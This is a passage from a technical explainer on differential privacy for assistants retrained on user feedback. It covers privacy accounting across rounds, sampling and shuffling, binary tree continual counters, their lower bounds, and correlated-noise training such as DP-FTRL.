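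The total δ is δ′ plus the δ values of the rounds. In the formula for ε, the first term bounds the mean loss. A single round's mean can't be as high as ε₀, because every output would then be e^ε₀ times as probable with the person's data as without it, and the probabilities would sum to more than one. A more careful version of this argument limits the mean to ε₀²/2. The second term allows for losses above the mean. It is the larger term while the privacy costs are small, so people often say that privacy cost grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

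Advanced composition improves on basic composition only over many rounds with a small ε each. If each round has ε₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0, then 1,752 rounds have a total ε of 37 at δ′ = 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 175 by basic composition. For 52 rounds, the two rules give nearly the same total. With ε₀ = 0.97, advanced composition is worse than basic composition until about 174 rounds, and for the weekly schedule of 52 rounds it gives 72 instead of 50. The 0.97 already includes a large allowance for bad luck, and the theorem adds another. Steinke points out the same redundancy in an analysis of noisy training.

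### Adding the ρ values

zCDP avoids the redundancy by keeping the whole bell curve until the end. Its definition bounds the average of $e^{(\alpha-1)Z}$, where Z is the loss. When independent losses add up, these averages multiply, so for two rounds

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{(\alpha-1)(Z_1+Z_2)}\big]\le e^{(\alpha-1)\alpha\rho_1}\,e^{(\alpha-1)\alpha\rho_2}=e^{(\alpha-1)\alpha(\rho_1+\rho_2)}.$$

Together, the two rounds satisfy (ρ₁ + ρ₂)-zCDP. The operator can therefore add up the ρ values for the year and convert the total to ε in one step with the earlier formula.

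| Updates | Rounds in a year | Total ρ | ε from the total ρ | ε by basic composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 12 | 0.12 | 3.4 | 12 |
| Weekly | 52 | 0.52 | 7.4 | 50 |
| Every five hours | 1,752 | 17.52 | 58 | 1,699 |

The basic figures are slightly too low for a fair comparison, because they come with a larger δ. Going from weekly to five-hourly updates multiplies the number of rounds by 34 and ε by about eight, whereas pure square-root growth would multiply ε by about six. The difference comes from the mean loss, which is already 17.5 for the five-hourly schedule. It would make up half of ε after about 9,200 rounds, or a little over five years, and from then on growth is closer to linear than to square-root.

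The 58 reflects a large loss of privacy, not just a very cautious δ. In the worst case, the average loss is 17.5, which means the outputs are 40 million times more probable with the person's data than without it. An attacker who knew everything else about the training would have little doubt that the data was used. The weekly total of 7.4 is a weak guarantee on paper, but the average loss there is only 0.52.

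The operator can also set the year's total privacy loss and calculate the noise required. To keep ρ at 0.52 over k rounds, each round can use 0.52/k, so the noise multiplier must be √(k/1.04). That is about 3.4 for monthly updates, 7.1 for weekly updates and 41 for updates every five hours. Fewer people leave feedback in five hours than in a week, which makes the noise in the average gradient larger still.

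Better accounting cannot remove the square root in general. Steinke proves that any DP method that answers k separate questions about the same data must have an average error that grows with √k, until its answers are hardly better than guesses. The proof uses a membership-inference attack that would succeed if the answers were more accurate. Successive totals of one stream are closely related questions, and *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes correlated noise that gives them less error at the same privacy level.

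Each round of a feedback loop depends on the earlier ones because the operator builds each model on the previous one. The ρ values still add up as long as each round meets its own ρ whatever the earlier rounds produced. If the operator also wants to choose each round's ρ along the way, it needs a stopping rule called a privacy filter. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) analyses rules of this kind.

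### What numerical accountants improve

The conversion from ρ to ε slightly overstates ε. For Gaussian noise, Steinke gives a formula for the smallest valid ε, which in the example is about 3.0, 6.7 and 54.5 instead of 3.4, 7.4 and 58. The models and the noise are the same, so the lower values describe the same protection more accurately.

Exact formulas are harder to find when rounds use different procedures or random samples of the data. In those cases, a program called a numerical accountant calculates the distribution of the total loss. It rounds the possible losses in each round to a fine grid and combines the distributions. *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) does this with the Fourier transform, which reduces the work for k identical rounds to raising each number in a list to the power k. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions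 Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) extends the method to rounds that differ, as they would in a loop whose batch size and noise change over the year.

A numerical accountant can guarantee a considerably smaller ε than Rényi accounting, a relative of zCDP that tracks a separate bound for each α. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024), Chua, Ghazi and colleagues analysed a training run of 10,000 steps on random samples, with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The numerical accountant gave an ε below 1.96, while Rényi accounting could only guarantee 3.43. The numerical accountant's approximation error has to be small compared with δ, though, and *A Randomized Approach for Tight Privacy Accounting* (2023) argues that accountants need to be accurate even for δ below 10⁻¹⁰.

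### Rounds with different people

These totals are for someone whose data enters every round. By parallel composition, a person whose data enters only one round has a total ρ of 0.01, even if the operator runs 1,752 rounds. Removing that person's data would change the output probabilities of that one round. Every other round, given the models released before it, would have the same output probabilities, so its privacy loss is zero. In *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) apply this rule to training in general, so one pass through the data in separate batches has the same privacy loss as a single step.

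Later users react to a model that the person's feedback helped shape. If the feedback reaches them only through the released model, their reactions add no privacy loss for that person, because they are post-processing.

The boundaries between rounds also have to stay fixed when a record is removed. Suppose an operator starts a new round after every 10,000 ratings. Removing one rating moves every later rating forward one place, so every later round changes. Kairouz and colleagues avoid this problem by defining neighbouring datasets so that a blank replaces the missing record. Operators that start rounds at scheduled times don't have this problem.

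Separate records are not enough if the same people keep coming back. If the operator clips each record separately and a user has mₜ records in round t, the worst-case cost to that user is

$$\rho_{\text{user}}=\rho\sum_t m_t^2.$$

Twenty records in one round give a privacy loss of ρ = 4, or ε ≈ 23, as in the earlier table, while one record in each of 20 rounds gives only ρ = 0.2, or ε ≈ 4.5, because the operator draws fresh noise every time. But using 20 small rounds reduces accuracy, since together they contain more noise than one large round with the same noise multiplier.

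The same rule can reduce the privacy cost within a round of preference training, which often has several phases. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives each phase its own part of the data. If P phases shared the data, each with privacy parameters ε and δ, the total under basic composition would be Pε and Pδ. However, splitting the data leaves each phase with fewer examples to learn from.

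### Old feedback or only new feedback

The company running the assistant can partly choose whether rounds share data. Suppose each person leaves feedback only once during the year, and the company retrains the assistant every week from the same starting model on all the feedback collected so far. Someone who contributed in the first week is in all 52 rounds and ends the year with ε ≈ 7.4, compared with 5.2 for someone from week 27 and 0.97 for someone from the last week. To make one promise to everybody, the company has to quote the highest figure, which keeps rising and reaches about 10.8 after the second year.

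If the company instead continues from the previous model and trains only on the new week's feedback, anyone who leaves feedback in only one week has ε ≈ 0.97 in this example, whether after one year or ten. The old model still contains traces of their feedback, but starting from it is post-processing, which adds no privacy loss. Someone who leaves feedback every week for a year accumulates privacy loss over 52 rounds under either policy.

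A company can easily depart from fresh-only training by accident. It may mix in old examples to preserve the model's earlier training, or reuse old prompts for reinforcement learning, and either raises ε. Limiting the number of rounds in which a record may appear makes ε predictable. With four weekly rounds per record, ε is about 2.0. If a company retrained weekly and used each record for five years, the longest Anthropic says it keeps feedback, ε would reach about 18.

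Retraining on everything uses more data per round, but for a simple running sum this doesn't make up for the repeated privacy loss. To keep everyone's yearly ρ at 0.01, an operator that reuses all feedback needs a noise multiplier of 51 every week. An operator that uses each week's feedback once needs a multiplier of only 7.1. The combined noise grows as it adds up the weekly sums, but reaches 51 only in week 52, so its total is less noisy until then. Neural networks complicate the comparison because a record's gradient changes as the model changes, so training on an old record again can add new information.

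### Random sampling

Training on a random part of the data can make a step much cheaper. If each record has a probability p of being in the batch, then with probability 1 − p the output doesn't depend on a given person at all, and an observer does not know which case applies. For a procedure that has ε and δ when the record is certain to be included, sampling improves the guarantee to

$$\varepsilon'=\ln\big(1+p(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\big),\qquad \delta'=p\,\delta.$$

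With ε = 0.97 and p = 1%, ε′ is about 0.016. This effect is called amplification by sampling, and *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) gives a general method for analysing it under different sampling schemes. Measured by ρ, the privacy loss from each step is roughly proportional to p², provided there is enough noise. The total loss from a hundred steps, each using a random 1% of the data, is then about a hundredth of the loss from one step on all the data, up to a constant factor.

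The formula depends on how the operator draws the sample. Steinke gives a counterexample in which a procedure uses everyone's data with probability p and nobody's otherwise. Each person is included with probability p, but there is no useful amplification because the output may reveal whether the data was used. The usual analysis requires Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently.

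In a live feedback stream, by contrast, the people in a five-hour batch are those who used the assistant in those five hours, and a colleague or family member may well know that somebody did. No random selection makes that person's inclusion uncertain. Kairouz and colleagues describe a similar obstacle in federated learning, where models train on data that stays on users' devices. They note that the available population varies so widely over time that uniform sampling may be infeasible. An operator also can't sample from feedback that people haven't written yet, so in the first week it has to use most of what has arrived or train on very little.

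The operator could discard feedback at random. Keeping each record with a probability of 10% would lower the round's ε from 0.97 to about 0.15, but it would also make the average gradient about ten times noisier. If the operator instead kept all the records and multiplied the noise by ten, the gradient would be about as noisy and ε would be lower, at 0.10.

Sampling is more useful inside a round, once the operator has stored a set of feedback and can make many small random draws from it. Most training software departs from the theory here by shuffling the data and going through it in batches of fixed size, because Poisson batches vary in size and are awkward to process. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) notes that shuffling makes the batches dependent. A record that is in one batch cannot be in another, so sums from batches without the record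 can reveal which batch contains it. In the 10,000-step run for which Poisson sampling gave an ε below 1.96, Chua and colleagues proved that shuffling has an ε above 10.99. Using the data in a fixed order gives practically the same figure. At a noise multiplier of 1.3, the gap was still more than eightfold, with an ε of 0.031 for Poisson sampling and at least 0.26 for shuffling.

Many developers nonetheless shuffle their data and report the Poisson figure. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, showed that the gap remains substantial over several passes through the data, and trained models with true Poisson sampling at scale by spreading the work over many machines. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) audited shuffled training and measured up to four times as much leakage as the published guarantees allowed. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026)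 reports that many large-scale systems still use shuffled batches for efficiency. For an assistant that learns from feedback in the order it arrives, developers should use the fixed-order figure, which is an ε of 11 rather than 2 in Chua and colleagues' example.

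## What does it cost to release a result after every update?

An operator can publish a result after every round with far less noise than ordinary composition requires by using the overlap between consecutive results. In a feedback loop, these results are almost the same, because the total after round 101 is the total after round 100 plus the feedback received since. Ordinary composition doesn't use this overlap, because it treats every round as a new query on the data.

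The theory now called continual release comes from *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* by Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) and from Chan, Shi and Song (2010). A mechanism, meaning a randomised procedure that protects privacy, receives a stream of data x₁, x₂, …, x_T and publishes an output aₜ after each step. An attacker can save every output, so the usual (ε, δ) guarantee has to cover the whole sequence a₁, …, a_T. Neighbouring streams have the same length and differ at one step.

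Dwork and colleagues imagined a website where people checked their symptoms for swine flu while health officials watched the regional totals. They expected each visitor to use the site about once, so hiding a single visit was enough. For an assistant, the equivalent unit of privacy is one feedback record.

### A running count of thumbs-up

The simplest task is to publish a running total of the assistant's thumbs-up ratings after every round. One rating changes one round's count by at most 1. If the totals were exact, anyone could subtract the previous total from the current one to get that round's count, so the operator has to add noise somewhere.

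One method adds fresh noise to each published count. The other adds noise once to each round's number and publishes running sums of the noisy numbers. As in the earlier weekly example, both end the year with the same amount of noise, √T times what a single release needs. Henzinger and Safavi compare the two methods for δ = 0 in *Securing Dynamic Data*, where fresh noise on every count gives a much larger error, proportional to T.

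With a total privacy budget of ρ = 0.01 for the year (ε ≈ 0.97 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰), releasing a single count requires noise with a standard deviation of about 7 thumbs-up. Releasing 1,752 counts with fresh noise in each requires a standard deviation of 296 thumbs-up per count, which is 42 times as large.

### The binary tree

Both 2010 papers present the binary tree mechanism as a compromise between these methods. The operator groups rounds into blocks, called nodes, whose lengths are powers of two, and adds noise to each block's total. It then computes each running count by adding up as few of these noisy totals as possible. Eight rounds give four levels of nodes: eight single rounds, four pairs, two blocks of four and one block of eight.

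| Round | Nodes that a rating from this round enters | Nodes summed for the count after this round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1–2, 1–4, 1–8 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1–2, 1–4, 1–8 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 3, 3–4, 1–4, 1–8 | 1–2, 3 |
| 4 | 4, 3–4, 1–4, 1–8 | 1–4 |
| 5 | 5, 5–6, 5–8, 1–8 | 1–4, 5 |
| 6 | 6, 5–6, 5–8, 1–8 | 1–4, 5–6 |
| 7 | 7, 7–8, 5–8, 1–8 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 |
| 8 | 8, 7–8, 5–8, 1–8 | 1–8 |

The binary form of the round number determines which nodes to add. Since 7 = 4 + 2 + 1, the count after round 7 is the sum of the nodes for a block of four rounds, a block of two and a single round. The operator draws the noise for each node once and reuses the noisy total in every count that needs it. The counts are post-processing of the noisy nodes, so releasing them adds no further privacy loss.

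Each rating enters one node per level. The nodes within a level cover different rounds, so by parallel composition a rating's privacy loss from the whole level is no more than its loss from one node. The operator can give each of the four levels a quarter of ρ, which makes the noise in each node twice as large as for a single release. Leaving out the nodes that a running count never uses, such as 5–8, wouldn't allow less noise, because the count uses all four nodes that a rating from round 1 enters.

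A tree isn't worth using for eight rounds. The count after round 7 sums three nodes, so its noise is 2√3 ≈ 3.5 times that of a single release, compared with 2.8 times when every count gets fresh noise. The tree gives less noise on longer streams because doubling the number of rounds adds only one level.

| Releases | Noise compared with one release: fresh noise each time | Noise compared with one release: tree, at its worst |
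|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 52 (weekly for a year) | 7.2 | 5.5 |
| 1,752 (every five hours for a year) | 42 | 10.5 |
| 17,520 (every five hours for ten years) | 132 | 14.5 |

With 1,752 rounds, the tree has 11 levels and each count needs at most 10 nodes, which gives a factor of √(11 × 10) ≈ 10.5. At ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is at most 74 thumbs-up, compared with 296 when every count gets fresh noise. Reaching 74 with fresh noise would require raising ρ to 0.16, which would increase ε from 0.97 to about 4.0. The tree helps much less with weekly updates.

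The analysis so far covers a single rating, and the tree protects people less well when they leave several. Suppose someone leaves one rating in each of the first 20 rounds. If the operator adds noise separately to every round, that person's privacy loss is 20ρ. In the tree, all 20 ratings fall into the same large nodes, where their effects add up before the operator adds noise. The privacy loss is then more than 250ρ, and ε for that person is about 18. Spreading the 20 ratings over the year would reduce the loss, since distant ratings share only the largest nodes.

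### Why no counter does fundamentally better

For sixteen years nobody knew whether another private counter could be more accurate than the binary tree mechanism. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) and *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) settled the question. Both papers study the largest error over all T counts, averaged over the mechanism's randomness, for the stream that makes this average largest. Up to a constant factor, this error can't be smaller than the values below.

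| Proved by | Conditions | Minimum error, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Bairaktari and colleagues | δ = 0; ε below 1 and above $T^{-1+c}$ for some constant c > 0 | $(\log T)^2/\varepsilon$ |
| Bairaktari and colleagues | δ positive but below a small constant; ε as above | $(\log T)^{3/2}/\max(\varepsilon,\delta)$ |
| Harrison and Leeman | δ at most 1/T; ε at most 1; Tε at least a constant C₀ | $(\log T\varepsilon)^2/\varepsilon$ |
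| Harrison and Leeman | δ between 1/T and ε/2; ε and Tε as above | $(\log T\varepsilon)^{3/2}\sqrt{\log(\varepsilon/\delta)}\,/\,\varepsilon$ |

The tree achieves the first bound with Laplace noise. With Gaussian noise and a fixed δ, it matches the second bound's dependence on T. In practice δ should shrink as the data grows, and Harrison and Leeman add this case. They find that, apart from constants, a δ below 1/T helps no more than δ = 0. They also prove matching bounds for the mean squared error, which matters more for machine learning. For very small ε, the tree must be changed slightly to be optimal, by first grouping the steps into blocks of about 1/ε.

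Harrison and Leeman's proof shows how an attacker could exploit an accurate counter. It starts with a random stream that repeats every bit several times, and a second stream that differs only in one of these runs, at a secret place, where the bits have the opposite value. The attacker takes the counts published for the first stream and subtracts the second stream's exact counts. Before the secret place, the difference is the counter's error, and from there on it also includes a step up or down. To find the step, the attacker splits the stream into quarters, compares them, and repeats this within smaller and smaller parts. This search would often succeed if the counter were accurate. But privacy requires nearly the same outputs if the second stream had been the input, and then there would be no step to find. The errors must therefore be large enough to hide the combined evidence from all levels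 of the search.

Harrison and Leeman used ChatGPT 6 Astra and several Gemini models to discover the key ingredients of this proof, starting from an earlier result by Bairaktari and Larsen. *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Upadhyay, 2026) attributes the argument to Astra and proves several central claims that the first version only stated.

These theorems describe how error grows and can't be used to calculate the error of a particular counter. The constant C₀ in Harrison and Leeman's proof is $e^{5500}$, so no real stream is long enough to meet the condition. Other ways of arranging the noise can still give a smaller error than the tree by a constant factor, which is useful in practice. Rare events are also an exception. Bairaktari and colleagues note that if the stream contains only E events and E is much smaller than T, a known counter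 has an error of about log T + (log E)². A count of something like hearts, which Meta's users give to about one message in a thousand, may qualify.

Both 2026 results hold even if the operator knows the whole stream before publishing anything. The cost they describe comes from publishing many related counts, so waiting until December to publish all of the year's counts at once would not avoid it. *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries* (2024) had already distinguished this cost from the cost of answering before later data arrives, and showed that the second cost can also apply to counters.

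### Choosing the best-liked behaviour

A company testing several styles of answer may want to switch to the most popular one after every round. Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* that tasks of this kind can be much harder than counting.

In their setting, each of T records answers d yes-or-no questions, for instance whether the user liked the answer's length, tone, examples and so on. After every record the mechanism names the attribute with the most yeses. Its error is the number of yeses by which its choice falls short of the true leader. A single release can keep this to about (log d)/ε. For releases after every record, with ε at most 1, δ much smaller than ε/T and T sufficiently large, the error on the worst stream is at least

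$$\min\left\{\frac{T^{1/3}(\log d)^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{2/3}},\ \frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon},\ T\right\},$$

leaving out constants and some logarithms. With enough attributes, the first term applies, and the error is about $T^{1/3}$ times that of a single release. Jain and colleagues prove a similar bound for publishing the leader's total without naming the leader.

The proof for totals constructs a difficult stream. The stream starts with n real records, followed by n artificial records that have only the first attribute. That attribute now has the largest total, so the published maximum reveals its total among the real records. Another n artificial records, which have every attribute except the first, cancel this lead, and the same steps are then repeated for each remaining attribute. By the end, the mechanism has published all d totals for the same set of real records, which is known to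 require a lot of noise.

A simple method comes close to the bound. The operator recalculates the leader k times at regular intervals and keeps the old answer in between. Composition makes the noise grow with √k, while the answer can be up to T/k records out of date. Ignoring ε and logarithms, the two errors are equal at $k=T^{2/3}$, where each is $T^{1/3}$. In the loop with 1,752 rounds, choosing a style every twelfth round would give 146 choices a year. The noise would be 12 times that of a single choice instead of 42 times, and the style in use would be at most two and a half days out of date.

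For most companies that only want to pick a popular style, the bound is less of an obstacle than it looks. With a million records and ε = 1, the $T^{1/3}$ term is 100, but it applies only above about 10,000 attributes, where √d exceeds it. For ten attributes, √d is about 3, and the operator can run a separate tree for each with moderate overhead. Even an error of 100 yeses in a million would rarely lead to a noticeably worse choice.

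The amount of noise needed also depends on how many styles each rating affects. If each rating concerns only one style, it enters only one of the ten trees, so every tree can use the same amount of noise as a single counter. The largest error among the ten noisy totals is somewhat bigger than a typical one, but this gap grows very slowly with the number of styles. The $T^{1/3}$ bound doesn't apply here because its proof uses artificial records that affect many attributes at once. Chan, Shi and Song had already extended their counter so that websites could keep publishing lists of their most popular items.

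Real streams are also easier to handle than the one in the proof. Jain and colleagues cite work by Cardoso and Rogers on practical streams, where the leading item seldom changes. The bound becomes a concern for a company that scores every conversation on thousands of attributes and switches to the current winner after each round, especially if the attributes are nearly tied or people try to manipulate the ratings.

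### When ratings depend on earlier ratings

The definition so far compares two streams that differ at only one step, but in a feedback loop, changing one step can change much of the later stream too. If one person's thumbs-up makes the next model slightly chattier, other people see different answers and rate them differently, and some ask different questions.

A privacy proof that assumes the stream is independent of the outputs can fail badly when later records depend on earlier outputs. For example, a mechanism could publish a random 20-digit code in the first round, then publish all the raw ratings if a later record contains that code. For any stream fixed in advance, a match is so unlikely that a tiny δ covers it. But in a live service, a user can read the code and type it in, which would release everyone's ratings.

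Jain and colleagues' adaptive model closes this gap. In this model, an adversary writes each record after seeing all the earlier outputs. At one step the adversary submits two records, such as a person's real rating and a blank, and the mechanism receives one of them, but the adversary isn't told which. The adversary then writes the remaining records, still responding to what the mechanism publishes. The mechanism satisfies DP in the adaptive model if everything the adversary sees has nearly the same probability whichever of the two records the mechanism received, within the usual ε and δ. The model also has a zCDP version.

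The adversary plays both the attacker and all the other users, so the model covers any way people might react to a new release. But it covers only influence that passes through the releases. If someone rates an answer and persuades ten colleagues to rate it too, the colleagues' ratings depend directly on that person, and a guarantee for one record doesn't hide the group's combined ratings.

Jain and colleagues prove that the tree and recalculating at regular intervals with fresh noise both satisfy the adaptive definition. Their lower bounds also apply, because an adaptive adversary can ignore the outputs. *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (Chan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a checklist for other mechanisms. Each release must use fresh randomness and only data that has already arrived. Later data that is the same in both versions of the game must not change how much a release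 reveals about the one record that differs. A mechanism that meets these conditions keeps its ε and δ when users react to it.

This is easy to check for the tree. Every new node gets its own noise, and other people's ratings shift a node's total equally whether or not the disputed rating is in it. Fresh randomness alone isn't enough, and Chan and colleagues give a two-round counterexample. A mechanism that fails the checklist may still be safe, but its designers then need a separate proof for a service whose users respond to it.

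### When one absence moves everyone else

If a missing record leaves an empty place in the stream, the tree hides both what someone rated and whether they took part. But sometimes later records move up to fill the gap. *Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation* (Andersson, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a COVID testing centre that takes one person per time slot and publishes a running count of positive tests. If one person stays away, everyone after them is tested one slot earlier, up to the first empty slot.

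They call two streams edit-neighbouring if such a shift turns one into the other. The shift changes the running count by at most 1 at any moment, but it can change many of the tree's nodes. Suppose each of the 1,752 rounds takes one rating, and the ratings alternate between thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Moving everyone by one place then reverses every rating, so all the single-round nodes change instead of just one. The published counts use half of these nodes, which is enough to raise ρ from 0.01 to 0.80 and ε from 0.97 to about 9.4.

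Andersson and colleagues prove that any counter whose noise doesn't depend on the data, such as the tree, needs an error of roughly $T^{1/3}/\varepsilon^{2/3}$ to hide a shift, if ε is at most ½ and δ is much smaller than ε/T. They then build a counter that adapts to the data and brings the error back to about the ordinary level, up to a constant factor. It can use any standard private counter as a component.

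They also tested a simple attack on simulated streams of 10,000 steps, in which the chance of a 1 alternated between 10% and 90% every ten steps. The attacker knew this pattern and tried to tell from the published counts whether an extra record had pushed everything back one place. Two standard counters needed 9 times and 3 times as much error as the new one to hold the attacker to 55% correct guesses. The attack would probably be weaker on real approval ratings, which are unlikely to swing so sharply, but the test shows that the problem can appear on streams of moderate length.

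In an assistant's feedback loop, such shifts occur when each round starts after a fixed number of ratings. They can also occur on a fixed schedule if the operator limits the number of ratings per round and carries the rest over to the next.

Chan and colleagues handle such loops by collecting records in a queue and releasing them to training in batches of random size, between U and 2U. One extra or missing record then changes at most two neighbouring batches, because the random boundaries prevent the shift from spreading. An ordinary tree can cover those changes if it runs on half of the ε left after batching. U must be proportional to (1/ε) log(1/δ), where ε and δ are the shares of the privacy budget set aside for batching. If these are 0.5 and 10⁻¹⁰, U is about 46 records times a constant. The wait in the queue grows only with the square of the logarithm of the stream's length, so it would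 matter little for a busy assistant. The guarantee covers the timing of the releases as well as their content, and it still holds when users react to each new model.

### Counting with no end date

The amount of noise in the ordinary tree depends on the number of rounds, so the operator has to set that number in advance. If the operator plans for one year, the tree has no levels left in the second. Planning for a century avoids this but requires more noise from the first day.

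A simple solution when the end date is unknown is to start a new tree for each period and double the period length each time, so that periods last one, two, four, eight rounds and so on. Each rating belongs to only one period, so every tree can use the full ρ. The running count is the sum of the noisy totals from all finished periods and the current tree's output. This adds only a little noise compared with a tree built for a known length. Within the first 1,752 rounds, the noise is at most 12.4 times that of a single release, compared with 10.5 for a tree built for exactly that length. At ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is at most 88 thumbs-up instead of 74.

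This counter can run forever without increasing the privacy loss for any single rating, though its noise keeps growing very slowly. *Private Continual Counting of Unbounded Streams* (2025) requires such mechanisms to keep the noise at any given time bounded, however long the stream becomes. The paper also treats smoothly changing error as an advantage. In the ordinary tree for 1,752 rounds, the count after round 1,023 adds ten nodes and the count after round 1,024 uses only one, so the noise drops from 10.5 times that of a single release to 3.3 times. An operator who promises a maximum error has to plan for the noisiest rounds.

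Another option is to let old data lose some of its protection. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (2024) describes counters for endless streams that allow more privacy loss for a record as it ages. This makes sense for data that soon becomes harmless, such as someone's location in last year's traffic. It suits assistants less well, because people tell them about illnesses and family conflicts that may be just as sensitive ten years later.

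## How is a model trained on a stream of feedback with correlated noise?

The counters from the previous section can also train a model, because gradient descent computes a running sum. It starts from weights θ₀ and in each round subtracts the new gradient g, multiplied by a learning rate γ. After t rounds, the weights are

$$\theta_t=\theta_0-\gamma\,(g_1+g_2+\dots+g_t).$$

Here gₜ is the sum of everyone's gradients in round t, each clipped with a cap of 1. An observer who knows θ₀ and γ can compute the running sum of the gradients from θₜ, but learns nothing else about the feedback from it. Each round adds one number for every model weight to this running sum, rather than the single number it would add to a count of thumbs-up. If the operator publishes all the running sums privately, computing the models from them is post-processing and adds no privacy loss.

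The operator computes each gradient on a model that already contains the noise from earlier rounds, so the gradients depend on that noise. Pillutla and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise, the privacy guarantee is the same as if the models had been fixed in advance.

### Training with a noise tree

Kairouz and colleagues built a training algorithm on the binary tree and called it DP-FTRL, for "differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader". The operator does the following:

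1. Publish the starting model θ₀.
2. Set up an empty tree for the planned number of rounds and choose the noise for its nodes.
3. When new feedback arrives, compute its gradients on the current model, clip them and add them up.
4. Add the result to every tree node that covers the current round.
5. Read the noisy running sum s from the tree.
6. Find the weights θ that minimise ⟨s, θ⟩ + ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2γ), publish them and go back to step 3.

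In step 6, ⟨s, θ⟩ is the sum of each weight times the matching entry of s, so minimising it moves the weights against the summed gradient. The other term penalises distance from the starting model. The minimum is at θ₀ − γs, which is also the result of gradient descent with a noisy sum. Step 6 differs from gradient descent only if the operator restricts the weights to a certain range or uses another penalty.

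DP-FTRL needs no random sampling of users. In a tree for n rounds, a record's gradient enters at most ⌈log₂(n+1)⌉ nodes, whichever round it arrives in. With a noise multiplier z for each node, the privacy loss for one record is therefore at most

$$\rho=\frac{\lceil\log_2(n+1)\rceil}{2z^2}.$$

For 1,752 rounds and ρ = 0.01, z is about 23.5. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the order of the data, so an operator can train on feedback as it comes in, from whoever is using the assistant.

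Kairouz and colleagues compared DP-FTRL with ordinary noisy training, which adds independent noise at every step, on three image datasets. Ordinary training without the benefit of random sampling was less accurate at its highest ε than ordinary training with it was at its lowest. DP-FTRL was more accurate than the sampled version at the larger values of ε and, with batches four times as large, at least as accurate at almost every ε. They also trained a model to predict the next word in Stack Overflow posts, using 100 users per round for 1,600 rounds. DP-FTRL reached about 21% accuracy at ε ≈ 18.7, compared with about 19% at ε ≈ 18.2 for independent noise and 25.15% for training without privacy.

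### Splitting the running sum into two matrices

The tree is one of many ways to correlate noise. To describe them all, let G be the matrix whose rows are the gradients g₁, g₂ and so on, and let A be the matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. The rows of AG are then the running sums. The operator chooses two matrices with A = BC, fills a matrix Z with independent Gaussian noise, and publishes

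$$B(CG+Z)=AG+BZ=A\,(G+C^{-1}Z).$$

(From here on, C is this matrix, not the clipping cap.) As the expression on the right shows, the operator runs ordinary gradient descent but adds the correlated noise C⁻¹Z to the gradients. C has only zeros above the diagonal, so the noise for a round never depends on later rounds.

The privacy loss depends on C and on the size of the noise in Z, because CG + Z is the only part that uses the feedback and multiplying by B is post-processing. If one person takes part only in round t, removing their data changes CG by at most the length of column t of C. The length of the longest column is the sensitivity of C, and with noise of standard deviation τ in Z,

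$$\rho=\frac{\text{sens}(C)^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

The error in the running sums is BZ. Its standard deviation after round t is τ times the length of row t of B, so for a fixed ρ the worst error is proportional to the length of C's longest column times the length of B's longest row. Adding independent noise to every gradient corresponds to C = I, the identity matrix, and adding fresh noise to every running sum corresponds to C = A. In both cases the product of the two lengths is √n.

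### Three rounds by hand

Suppose the operator subtracts half of the previous round's noise draw each time. For three rounds, the matrices are

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac12&1&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix},\quad
C^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ -\tfrac12&1&0\\ 0&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix},\quad
B=AC^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac12&1&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The operator draws noise terms z₁, z₂ and z₃ and adds z₁ in round 1, z₂ − ½z₁ in round 2 and z₃ − ½z₂ in round 3. The total noise in the sum after round 3 is ½z₁ + ½z₂ + z₃ instead of z₁ + z₂ + z₃.

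Cancelling noise also helps an attacker. Adding half of the noisy gradient from round 1 to the one from round 2 removes z₁ and leaves g₂ + ½g₁ + z₂, so someone who knows g₂ gets a second look at g₁, at half strength. The first column of C lists the strengths of all three looks at g₁, which are 1, ½ and ¼. Its length is √(1 + ¼ + 1/16) ≈ 1.15, so the operator has to make every noise draw 15% larger.

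| Noise | Longest column of C | Longest row of B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in each gradient | 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Fresh noise in each running sum | 1.73 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Half of the last draw subtracted | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.40 |

At the same ρ, the noisiest running sum has 19% less noise than with either simple method. Individual gradients are up to 28% noisier than with independent noise, but the published models depend on the running sums. Pillutla and colleagues show the same effect in a 40-step simulation with a better noise pattern, where the average error of a single gradient rose from 1.10 to 1.70 while that of the running sums fell from 6.02 to 2.34.

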